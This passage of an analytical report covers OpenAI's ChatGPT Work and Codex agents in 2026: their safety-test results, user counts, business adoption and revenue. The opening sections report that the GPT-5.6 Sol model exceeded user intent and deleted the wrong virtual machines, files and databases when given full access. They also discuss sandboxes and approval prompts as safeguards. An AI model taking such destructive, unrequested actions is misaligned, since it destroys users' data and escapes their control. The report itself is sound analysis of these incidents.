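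A second test is more relevant to Work because it covers Computer Use. Sol followed the rules for asking the user first in 98% of cases involving financial transactions, 99% involving high-stakes messages, and 93% involving other actions that need confirmation. Auto-review might catch some of the failures.

OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave in OpenAI employees' coding sessions. Sol went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI said the absolute rates remained low. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is deleting users' files, databases, and virtual machines* (2026) reported that in one of OpenAI's examples, Sol was told to delete certain virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and deleted the wrong ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* noted that instructions to be especially persistent made this kind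 of behaviour worse.

OpenAI therefore advised people to supervise Sol when it writes code, especially on long tasks. On the same day, it promoted an agent built on Sol that could be left to work for hours.

None of these figures measures how often Work or Codex makes errors in ordinary use. Sottiaux said the deletions happened "extremely rarely", and there were only a handful of reports among millions of users. But the risk was concentrated among people who used full access, and OpenAI didn't say how many people did.

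### Would the safeguards have helped?

These safeguards would very probably have saved Shumer's files. As OpenAI described it in March, Codex's Auto setting would have required Shumer's approval to delete his home folder, unless he had opened all of it as his project. Auto-review is also meant to reject such high-risk commands, according to Sottiaux's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

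Vaughan (2026) goes further in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writing that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approvals on. That is encouraging, but he was writing in July about a small number of cases, most of them known from social media posts.

Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 240 GB after turning the sandbox off by switching to full access, because Codex kept having trouble creating files inside it. In July, Windows users complained to the Codex team on Reddit that Codex kept running into its own sandbox, wasting their time and tokens. The team admitted that it had neglected Windows because it mostly develops on Macs, and said GPT-5.6 would improve matters. Protecting Windows users from deleted files therefore depended partly on making the sandbox less annoying.

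The sandbox would have been less certain to save Lemos's database. Codex normally asks before it uses the network, so he might have seen a request to connect. But a developer who expects the agent to run tests could easily approve that request without realising which database the tests would erase. The server case is harder still, because restarting a server requires broad control over it. For jobs like these, it is safer to give the agent a login that can't delete live data and to keep a backup it can't reach.

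## How many people took it up, and what analysts concluded

OpenAI's published counts after the launch combine Work with Codex, so they can't show how many people took up Work itself. The two agents' combined weekly users grew from a little over 5 million in early July to more than 35 million at the end of September.

### OpenAI's counts, in order

| Date (2026) | Figure | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
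| 2 June | More than 5 million | "Weekly active users" of Codex |
| 9 July | More than 5 million | People who "use Codex every week" |
| 12 July | 6 million | Active users of Codex and Work |
| 16 July | 9 million | Active users of Codex and Work |
| 31 July | More than 1 billion | "Active users" of OpenAI's models |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Weekly users of Work and Codex |
| 29 September | More than 1.2 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
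| Early December | More than 1.2 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT, over 100 million of them paying |

OpenAI gave the same figure for Codex, 5 million users, in June and again five weeks later, on 9 July. The June figure was already more than six times the number in February, when the desktop app came out, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). At that rate of growth, the true number on 9 July was probably higher, and some of the people counted in the next milestone had probably started using Codex before Work launched.

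The milestones then came almost daily. Sottiaux announced 6 million users on 12 July and 7 million about 24 hours later, according to 董's article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on a Chinese financial news site. 虎嗅网 dates 8 million to the early hours of 15 July, China time, and 9 million to the next day.

Nine million is still only about 0.8% of ChatGPT's users. That share assumes 1.1 billion users, the midpoint between the roughly 1 billion OpenAI reported at the end of July and the 1.2 billion it reported two months later. More than half of the 9 million had probably been using Codex already, which leaves at most 4 million newcomers, or fewer than one ChatGPT user in 250.

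### Why the first week proves little

Sottiaux did not define "active user" in the milestones, and 虎嗅网 noted that OpenAI gave neither the time period nor what a person had to do to count. 董 calls the figures weekly, which is probably right because OpenAI had always counted Codex users by the week. But someone who opened Work once out of curiosity may count the same as someone who used it to finish a report.

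The desktop app, which opened in Work until 16 July, may also have added people who only meant to chat.

The combined total is a poor measure of how many people chose the new product, because Codex users were moved to the new app automatically. The move didn't raise the total, since OpenAI was already counting those users.

GPT-5.6 also came out the same day, and OpenAI was suspending limits and restoring quotas all week. According to 董, Altman wrote on 14 July that use of the agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week. The number of users had grown by 60% at most, from 5 million to 8 million, so average use per person had risen by at least half. People would use the agents more after their quotas were restored or while trying a new model.

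The demand was real, though. Sottiaux said the team hadn't announced the 9 million promptly because it was too busy keeping the system stable. OpenAI was also growing while Anthropic gave away more usage of its own, having reset Claude's limits on the evening of the launch. 虎嗅网 seems to have been right, as of July, to conclude that OpenAI had won more opportunities to be used but that this didn't prove people had accepted the product's new arrangement.

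### From 9 million to 35 million

At its developer conference in September, OpenAI announced more than 35 million weekly users for Work and Codex, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is almost four times the July figure, in under eleven weeks. The September figure is harder to explain away than July's because by then the desktop app opened in Chat, the five-hour limit was back for Plus subscribers, and OpenAI was stating the period it counted.

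By then OpenAI had also brought Work to the web and phones for Plus and Business customers, added voice, and released GPT-6 models for both agents. The growth therefore doesn't prove that people liked the combined app, but it probably wasn't only curiosity about the launch, which would usually have faded before the end of September.

The 35 million people using agents were 2.9% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. That comparison is a bit unfair, because most ChatGPT users couldn't open Work on the website or in the phone app. Thirty-five million is about a third of the roughly 100 million paying users OpenAI reported that autumn, though the true share of subscribers using agents is probably lower, since Free users could run Codex on the desktop. Even so, agents look much more popular among paying users than among ChatGPT users as a whole.

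ChatGPT grew faster after the launch than before. It had reached 900 million weekly users in late February, and OpenAI had hoped to pass a billion early in the year, but rivals were competing harder, as CTV News reported. The Information wrote on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target. On these figures, it added about 100 million weekly users in the five months to July and 200 million in the next two months.

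The redesign probably explains little of this. An extra 200 million people must mostly be free users, and few of them probably came for Work. The start of the school year and ChatGPT's return to WhatsApp in Europe may have helped. OpenAI also worded the two figures differently. In July it said its "models" reached a billion active users, while its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

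Growth then seems to have slowed. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, again put weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. A month later the company was still saying "more than 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cited Bloomberg. Because these figures are rounded, ChatGPT could have gained tens of millions of users, but not another 200 million.

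The number of paying users roughly doubled over the year, to 100 million. DoNews reports that ChatGPT had over 50 million personal subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February. If the 100 million includes both groups, the rise since February is about 70%. Some of the new paying users presumably chose the cheap Go plan, so the rise is weak evidence of demand for Work.

### Web traffic and retention

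Estimates of ChatGPT's traffic put it far ahead of its rivals, but by different margins. In March, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. In May, The Next Web cited SimilarWeb figures that showed ChatGPT with only three times as many visits as Gemini. The figures could both be correct, because OpenAI's includes the mobile app, where ChatGPT's lead may be larger.

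*AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) covers a larger SimilarWeb study, published three weeks after the launch, which described a market that was both growing and splitting up. In early September, *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's US web traffic had risen 48% over a year. ChatGPT appears to have gained visits but lost share because its competitors grew faster. Most of the year Jarboe covers came before the redesign, so the 48% rise is not evidence for or against the redesign.

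Claude grew much faster from a smaller base. Its visits rose 540%, according to Similarweb data reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The share of new users still using Claude's website after six months also rose, from 25% to 45%.

OpenAI published a different measure of loyalty at the end of July. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). These figures presumably describe people who stayed, so they can't be compared with Claude's 45%. Anyone with six months' experience by then had joined by January, long before Work launched.

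A six-month retention figure for Work can't exist yet. The first people to try it will reach six months on 9 January 2027.

### What American businesses paid for

Ramp's monthly index is the best independent evidence on business customers because it is based on payments. It counts a company as an adopter if Ramp sees it pay for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp has data on more than 85,000 US businesses. The sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large companies that manage their spending through other providers such as American Express, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

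| Month (2026) | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | 43.5% | Almost 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The April figures, from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), are probably not comparable with the rest. Both companies gained almost seven points in one month, which looks more like a change in Ramp's sample or method than a rush of new customers. From May to October, OpenAI gained less than two points and Anthropic almost four.

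The launch barely shows in these numbers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* described July with the phrase "OpenAI underperforms", and OpenAI's share was flat in October. But the index would miss much of what OpenAI hoped for, because a company that already paid for ChatGPT counts once, whether two people use it for chat or the whole finance department moves its month-end close to Work.

Spending is a better test of that, and OpenAI did better on this measure. In August, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among these businesses in the third quarter. He thought developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed. Sizov's headline puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but OpenAI was ahead only in growth and was about four percentage points behind in adoption.

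By October the difference was small. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that spending on tokens rose 2.1% that month for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Spending understates use because prices were falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* had already found that the average price of a million tokens was down 41% from its March peak, and the price fell another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November post.

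Kharazian's figures by department are the most relevant to Work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but he thinks those teams may be running customer service chatbots, which are a different product from an agent that prepares a sales brief. He saw only modest growth in use by senior executives. If accountants and marketers had taken up Work on a large scale, engineering's share should have dropped further than it did, unless they were using subscriptions their companies already had.

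Spending is also concentrated. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. A typical company in that group spends $10,200 per employee each month, compared with $16.32 at the median company. OpenAI can therefore greatly increase its business revenue without reaching many more companies.

### What customers reported

OpenAI said in September that 2.5 million businesses used its products, up from over 2 million at the end of July. The figure covers all its products and presumably includes businesses with only one subscription.

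The detailed results are the ones OpenAI chose for its launch announcement. Zapier's review of its sales leads suited an agent because Work had to trace contacts across the sales database, email and other tools to find where nobody had followed up, which is tedious to do by hand for thousands of leads.

OpenAI also wrote that nearly 100% of its own teams, including finance and sales, used Work and Codex. A team could count as using them if only one member did, and OpenAI's employees have good reason to try their own company's products.

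None of these accounts includes a comparison group, the time people spent checking the results, or a customer who gave up on Work. They show what it can do in favourable conditions. A company deciding whether to buy it would learn more from a month's trial on its own reports.

### Revenue after the launch

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, the first in which Work was available for most of the period. That was almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Second-quarter revenue had grown by only 18%, to $6.7 billion.

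Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that business sales had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer sales had risen 20%, so that each now made up half of revenue (quoted in 杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, citing the Wall Street Journal). If each half was worth $5 billion, second-quarter sales were about $2.5 billion to businesses and $4.2 billion to consumers, which matches the reported total of $6.7 billion. Businesses therefore supplied about three-quarters of the growth. OpenAI had expected business sales to reach half of revenue by the end of the year, but they did so a quarter early.

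It is unclear how much of this came from Work. Friar credited products for coding and cybersecurity, along with assistants like dots. Dots can't have contributed much, since OpenAI introduced them on 29 September and the quarter ended the next day. Bloomberg credited new models, aggressive price cuts and the push into agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* pointed to newer models and enterprise products. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) did credit ChatGPT Work, along with coding tools and GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't say how much each contributed.

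OpenAI told investors that it ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month. The average for the quarter was $3.3 billion a month, so sales were rising quickly towards the end. Work had been out since the second week of the quarter, while GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers in September. The new models could explain the late rise at least as well as the redesign, but the timing is only weak evidence because companies take time to adopt a new tool.

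Brockman said at a conference on 4 November that annualised revenue had risen 70% during the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). This is consistent with the 50%, because he was comparing annualised revenue at the end of the quarter with that at the start. Blake wrote that OpenAI had cut its annualised figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, mentions no such cut and says $50 billion matches October press reports, which makes it the safer figure.

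OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents the Wall Street Journal saw. That works out to costs of about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The totals don't separate the cost of running agents from the cost of training new models, so they can't show whether Work makes money.

Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue had grown by about 47%, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. OpenAI had stopped falling behind, but its revenue had risen only from about 58% of Anthropic's in the second quarter to 59% in the third. The comparison overstates Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina noted.

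### Where analysts disagree

董 thought that putting Codex, Work and chat in one app had made the agents much easier to start using, and called the merger one of the direct causes of July's growth. 虎嗅网 was more doubtful and reported the view that GPT-5.6 and the move to a new app could account for much of the growth. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of people who had only chatted before 9 July and were still giving Work tasks three months later. The combined total, even at 35 million, can't settle it because it also counts developers who took up Codex in August for the new model.

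On the business side, Bloomberg describes a company that has regained momentum. Kharazian is more cautious about the whole industry. He argues that spending is not spreading beyond technology, finance and technical services, and that the new uses outside engineering may suit cheap, fast models better than the expensive ones that earn OpenAI the most. He also expects SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, to become a third major competitor and push prices down. It had 6.3% of Ramp's businesses as customers in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. His forecast is based on a short run of data, but the price cuts have already happened.

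Сизов raises a related concern that companies switch between labs whenever one releases a better model. In July, Evans had said much the same about the labs' leads. If they are right, third-quarter gains driven by new models could reverse as quickly as they came, and OpenAI would need Work to give companies a reason to stay. Saved skills, scheduled tasks and connected accounts might keep them, since a company that left would have to rebuild these elsewhere.

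Friar expects sales through cloud providers other than Microsoft to add to growth in 2027. She said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held the company back and that Anthropic had shown her how well such sales could work. If she is right, business revenue could rise sharply that year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's design.

The two sides are partly looking at different customers. OpenAI's business sales can double while its share of Ramp's businesses stays flat if a small number of heavy users spend far more. To tell whether Work is spreading beyond those users, investors would need to see Work's revenue separately from revenue from Codex and the models OpenAI sells to developers. Knowing the share of customers who renew would also help.

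A stock market listing may provide some of this information. On 8 June, the day after the Financial Times report, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the US regulator. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had put off any listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to EconoTimes, Brockman said "I think so" when asked whether OpenAI could be ready in 2027, but gave no date. Anthropic's filing disclosed its revenue and losses for the quarter. OpenAI would have to disclose the same figures, but it could still report Work and Codex as a single business.
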